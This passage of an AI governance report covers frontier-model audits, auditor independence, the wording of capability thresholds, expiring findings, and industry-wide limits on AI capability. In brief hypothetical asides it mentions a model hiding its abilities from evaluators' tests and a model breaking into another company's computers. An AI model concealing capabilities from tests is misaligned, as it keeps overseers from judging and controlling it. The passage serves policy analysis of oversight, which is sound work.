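| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Whether claims about a particular system appear to be true | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | How well the company manages risks more broadly | Yes; a near-term goal for leading developers |
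| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet |

The difference between the levels matters most when a company is dishonest. Auditors at the first level could be misled much as TÜV Rheinland was by the breast implant maker PIP, because they mostly see what the company gives them. They might test a model and correctly report that it is bad at hacking, without knowing that the company has a stronger version. Auditors at the second level could also examine training records and interview staff, so they would be more likely to discover the stronger version. Only auditors at the fourth level could rule out that the company was hiding one.

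Auditors might need to see the inner workings of a company's models, its training processes, records of how it divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recognise that companies have good reasons to protect this material. They suggest showing the most sensitive items to a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that auditors cannot see directly. Such a summary would create a new problem if the company controlled the AI system that wrote it.

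The proposal also covers whole companies, not just their models. An audit that examined only products on sale would miss a company that tested a model well and then ignored the results, or one that used a dangerous model in-house without releasing it.

Audit findings can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Illinois requires only one audit a year, and a company may release several models in that time.

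To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues call for public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They urge research into payment schemes that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not choose one.

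Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper openly acknowledges the limits of current methods and states that half of its levels are out of reach.

### Too few methods and too few auditors

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, sees some of the same benefits in outside assessment but is more cautious about writing it into law. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company sued over a harmful model might point to a clean audit, even if the auditor never examined the fault that caused the harm.

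Good tests are also scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would be harder to interpret for AI, because two honest experts testing the same model for hacking ability may use different tools and get very different results.

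Supporters of audits reply that relying on companies' own assessments and disclosures would be worse. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and that publishing more information won't solve the problem because some details must stay secret and others need expert interpretation. They propose starting with existing audit methods and paying for research on better ones. They add that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts.

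The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputation every time they approve a set of accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse is good evidence that a bad audit can ruin an auditor. But Andersen approved the accounts despite the risk to its reputation, and it collapsed only after investors had lost their money.

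The supply of auditors is harder to judge. Few companies meet Illinois's tests of computing power and revenue, so the state will not need the thousands of assessments that the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme does. But each audit requires people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the developers, and the same few organisations keep appearing. Staff at three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. With so few candidates, assigning auditors at random would achieve little, and barring one for poor work could leave a developer with no one to hire. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, but these aims may conflict if every leading developer needs an auditor at once.

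An audit requirement can also fail when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer first decides whether its own tool does so. An employer that believes its recruiters still make the real decisions does not commission an audit.

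## How should a capability threshold be written so that it activates duties?

A capability threshold is most reliable if its duties apply until the developer shows that a model is very unlikely to have crossed it. If someone must first prove that the model is dangerous, a developer can avoid the duties by testing badly or not at all. How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful it would be to impose the duties wrongly or to lift them wrongly.

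### When a small chance is enough

Suppose a developer is unsure whether its new hacking model has crossed a threshold, and let p be the probability that it has. If the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, it wastes K on delays, computing power and lost customers. If it omits necessary safeguards, the average loss is L, the harm they would have prevented minus their cost.

On average, adding safeguards wastes (1 − p)K and omitting them loses pL. The developer should therefore add them when pL is larger than (1 − p)K, or

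p > K / (K + L).

Suppose K is $20 million, and a model past the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 billion in preventable damage if it has no safeguards. The expected damage is $1 billion, so L is $980 million, or 49 times K. The line is then 1/50, or 2%.

Now suppose the developer starts with a 10% estimate that its model has crossed the threshold. Its test catches 80% of models that have crossed and clears 95% of those that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and the test misses 20 of them. It also correctly clears 855 of the other 900. After a "not crossed" result,

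p = 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%.

This is above 2%, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model passed the test.

The result is close to the cutoff, and modest changes would reverse it. If the test caught 90% of the models that had crossed the capability threshold, p would fall to 1.2%. A second test as accurate as the original would cut p to about 0.5%, but only if the two tests miss models for unrelated reasons. If a model hides its ability from both tests, p stays above 2%.

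The example assumes that the developer can express deaths and delays in the same unit, that the safeguards work, and that the developer knows how accurate its test is. The last assumption is especially doubtful because few models have crossed these thresholds, so developers have had little chance to measure how often their tests miss a model that has.

It also includes everyone's losses, while a developer deciding for itself may count only its own. If the developer counted only the $80 million it would bear, its line would be 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. This is a reason for a legislator or regulator to set the line instead.

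The rule requires less caution when harm is small or easy to reverse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, similarly recommends a prompt response to harms that occur often and spread quickly, but advance capability thresholds and pre-deployment testing by developers where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse.

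### Three wordings and the burden of proof

A threshold's wording determines how high p must be before the duties apply. In the table, which uses the test described above, "has been shown to reach" means a probability of at least 95%, "is likely to reach" means more than 50%, and "cannot be ruled out" means more than 2%.

| What the developer knows | p | Do duties apply if the model "has been shown to reach" the threshold? | If it "is likely to reach" it? | If this "cannot be ruled out"? |
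|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has not tested the model | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| The test result is "not crossed" | 2.3% | No | No | Yes |
| The test result is "crossed" | 64% | No | Yes | Yes |

If a duty applies only once a model "has been shown to reach" a capability threshold, whoever wants safeguards must prove that the model is dangerous. Usually only the developer has the model and the test results, so the duty depends on evidence that the developer has the least reason to look for. The wording "is likely to reach" requires less proof, but a lack of evidence still favours the developer. If the duty applies whenever the capability "cannot be ruled out", the developer must show that its model is below the threshold.

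If developers tested 1,000 such models once each, a threshold worded "has been shown to reach" would activate no safeguards, and the loss would be $98 billion on average. With "is likely to reach", the loss would be about $20.5 billion, nearly all of it from the 20 dangerous models that the test missed. "Cannot be ruled out" would require safeguards on every model, 900 of them needlessly, at a cost of $18 billion.

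With the better test, which catches 90% of dangerous models, developers could safely drop the safeguards on the 865 models it cleared, and the average loss would fall to $10.7 billion. The strict wording therefore gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because they need a good test to be released from the duties.

Companies have already acted without proof that a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI tightened its security when early evidence suggested that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

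Taken literally, though, "cannot be ruled out" would cover every model, because no test reduces p to zero. In practice the developer would decide what counts as ruling something out, which brings back the vagueness of "many hardened systems". A stated probability such as 2% helps, but a developer that wants to avoid the duties may estimate 1.9%. The developer should at least have to publish its starting estimate and its evidence for the test's accuracy, so that others can repeat the calculation.

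Other industries put the burden of proof on the developer through a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants something similar before frontier training runs continue, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A developer that assesses itself decides whether its own argument is good enough, so the burden of proof constrains the developer much more if someone else can reject the argument.

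### A margin and a second trigger

A developer can also set its threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If breaking into four of 20 well-protected programs would be dangerous, for example, the duties might begin at two. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the framework's first version, Mowshowitz argues that no testers can draw out of a model everything that internet users eventually will, so developers have to allow for this when they set thresholds.

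But a margin also catches more harmless models. One solution is to attach lighter duties, such as further tests and better security, to the lower threshold and keep the more burdensome ones for the higher threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced, has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones and starts with inexpensive tests.

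A developer that uses both a margin and a 2% line can also count the same uncertainty twice. If it lowers the threshold because its tests miss some abilities, it should not allow for those missed abilities again when it estimates p.

A second trigger, such as training compute, helps when the capability tests are wrong or the developer has not run them. The duties would apply to the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, until the developer showed that the model was below the capability threshold. Many large models are harmless, but their developers could end the duties by running tests that show this.

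An incident could be another trigger. Suppose the model that passed the test later breaks into another company's computers, and that a model that has crossed the threshold is 20 times as likely to do this as one that has not. The estimate of p then rises from 2.3% to about 32%, far above the line. A rule based only on test scores would leave out this evidence.

An incident trigger activates duties too late to prevent the first break-in, but those duties can still prevent the next one. If the trigger also covers attempts that the developer's defences stopped, it can activate duties before any break-in succeeds.

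### Findings that expire

A "not crossed" finding can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the better test catches 90% of dangerous models in January, but by July users have found tools that the testers didn't have, so the January test effectively catches only 80%. All else equal, p, the probability that a model is dangerous despite a "not crossed" finding, has risen from 1.2% to 2.3%, and the finding no longer justifies leaving out the safeguards.

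Lawmakers can deal with this by giving each finding an expiry date. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, licensed outside organisations would verify every six months that large developers are reducing catastrophic risks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Six months may be too long for a model whose users quickly find better tools and too short for one that hardly anyone uses. A finding could instead expire early when the developer adds tools, trains the model further or learns of a better way to test it. In either case, the duties must begin when the finding expires unless the developer has a new one. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duties by letting the old finding lapse.

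Developers also need a deadline for deciding whether a threshold has been met. Existing deadlines mostly concern incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These deadlines do not help if a developer has worrying test results but spends months discussing whether they meet the threshold, for example whether four systems count as "many".

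A tight deadline could lead to rushed testing, which is why Anthropic lengthened its test interval. But if the safeguards apply while it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, as they did for Claude Opus 4, the developer can take as long as it likes to find out.

### Who learns of a "not crossed" decision

If developers report only the models they place above a threshold, the regulator sees only cases in which they have already accepted the duties and misses models they wrongly place below it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had this limitation. According to the California State Assembly, committee amendments required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document what they did about it.

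Developers should therefore file their decisions even when they conclude that a threshold has not been crossed, and include the test scores, the tools the testers used and any objections from staff. A regulator might not read the filings, but this problem is smaller for frontier AI than for household appliances because only a few companies train such models. Detailed results could also help attackers if they leaked, but California already exempts incident reports from its public records laws to protect trade secrets and security, and it could exempt these filings too.

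Reading a filing achieves little if the regulator cannot act on it. The European Commission can itself designate a model as subject to safety duties, but California's officials have no similar power. Critics can fairly object that officials know less about a model than its developer does, and may designate one to look cautious. A right of appeal would limit the harm from mistaken designations. If the safeguards stay on during the appeal, the loss from a mistaken designation is at most K, while the loss from a dangerous model without safeguards is L.

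Regulators also need employees who are willing to tell them what developers leave out of their filings. According to Skadden, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks when they report specific and substantial dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers every month.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies for this protection. An engineer who maintains the test computers might notice that the testers gave a model too little time, but not be protected because assessing risk is not part of the job. Companies may worry that protecting everyone would expose their secrets. A law can reduce that risk by protecting reports to a regulator without giving social media posts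 the same protection.

### Moving the line

Developers often revise their frameworks, and readers may not notice what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision left out which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. These omissions were more common when the developer weakened a commitment (70%) than when it strengthened one (52%). For 30% of the material changes, the account did not mention the change even in general terms.

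These figures depend on many judgements about wording. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share counted as weakened. AI models helped classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently.

California already requires developers to give their reasons for revising a document. Zhu proposes that they also list every change, because a developer can explain why it revised a document without revealing everything it altered. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies. For one revision, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the written summaries did not properly identify two of them.

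A list would expose a weaker threshold but would not stop a developer from adopting one just as a model approached the existing threshold. A law could prevent this by applying looser thresholds only to models whose training begins after the change, while applying tighter ones immediately. But a badly drafted threshold might then delay a harmless model for months. A regulator could grant exceptions, though the developer should have to show why the old threshold was wrong, not merely that it was inconvenient.

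A threshold can also loosen without being edited. If developers count only the danger a model adds to what is already available, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also points out that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers when others take fewer precautions. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its requirements after a rival's release raises the same problem, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

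### Penalties that discourage testing

A developer that takes on burdensome duties after a bad test result has a reason not to test. This is a serious problem if the duties apply only when a model "has been shown to reach" a capability, because the developer of an untested model then has no duties. If they apply whenever the capability "cannot be ruled out", the developer already has them before testing, so testing can only help it.

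Even under the strict wording, a developer may avoid retesting a model that is already on sale without safeguards. If a retest after six months shows that the model crossed the threshold long ago, a regulator may be able to fine the company for all six months. Firms may avoid auditing themselves for pollution for a similar reason.

A law could waive the fine for the earlier period if the developer tested on schedule, reported the result promptly and added the safeguards at once, but keep the full penalty for hiding a result. Such a waiver might reward careless developers, who could run a poor test, sell the model and confess later. To qualify, a developer should therefore also have to show that its original test met the standards of the time. This is another reason for the developer to file the details when it makes the decision.

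### Thresholds for the whole industry

A company that writes a strict threshold may lose business to one that does not. Researchers and developers have therefore proposed common thresholds, but they disagree about what to measure and who should set the thresholds.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum that every company would have to meet, with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. Following earlier work by Koessler and colleagues, they base thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each kind of attack,

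expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The danger of a model is the amount it adds to the harm criminals cause each year. Suppose they make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the annual harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm rises to $225 million, and the model has added $125 million. The method also adjusts for how the developer releases the model, because vetted customers are less likely to misuse it than anonymous ones, and people who can download it may remove its safeguards.

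This makes differently worded thresholds easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks describe roughly the same harm, even though a model could reach OpenAI's without triggering Google DeepMind's. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The weakness of this method is that many inputs to the cyberattack calculation are the researchers' own illustrative estimates, and the estimate they use for existing worldwide damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set any figure. For AI that automates AI research, they drop expected harm and ask whether progress has accelerated beyond its earlier trend. A developer that chose its own inputs would have as much freedom as one interpreting the word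 "many", so an outside body would have to set or check them.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues favour letting developers, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management while governments verify their claims. They warn that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, and that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They argue that California needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Verification makes false claims easier to catch, but a developer could still choose a lenient threshold and honestly meet it.

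OpenAI wants the leading developers to agree on "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose these limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

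OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged rival companies to adopt the measure a week earlier. He warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

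Like training compute, perplexity is a number that leaves little room for optimistic interpretation, provided that every company uses the same text and no model was trained on it. It also tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it reflects improvements in methods and data. But it does not show what a model can do in a particular field. Training a model to hack, or giving it better tools, could make it much more dangerous without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity might therefore work as a second trigger for closer testing, but it could not replace tests for specific dangers.

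OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where to set that threshold, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology researcher Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But as the proposal stands, each developer could still decide for itself whether it had met that burden.
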